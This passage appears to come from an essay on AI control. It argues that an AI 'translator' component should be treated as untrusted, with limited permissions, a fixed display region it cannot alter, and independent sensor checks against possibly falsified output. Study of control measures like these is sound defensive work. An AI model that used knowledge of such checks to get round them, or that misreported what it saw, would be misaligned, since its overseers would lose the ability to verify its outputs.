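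Security engineering helps more if developers keep treating the translator as untrusted and limit what it can do. The translator doesn't need permission to approve a network, alter the timetable or send the solver any problem it likes. A fixed program could list the lost services in a part of the screen that the translator can't change. The quadcopter's operator could similarly protect herself by comparing the camera's picture with a reading from a sensor outside the Linux partition.
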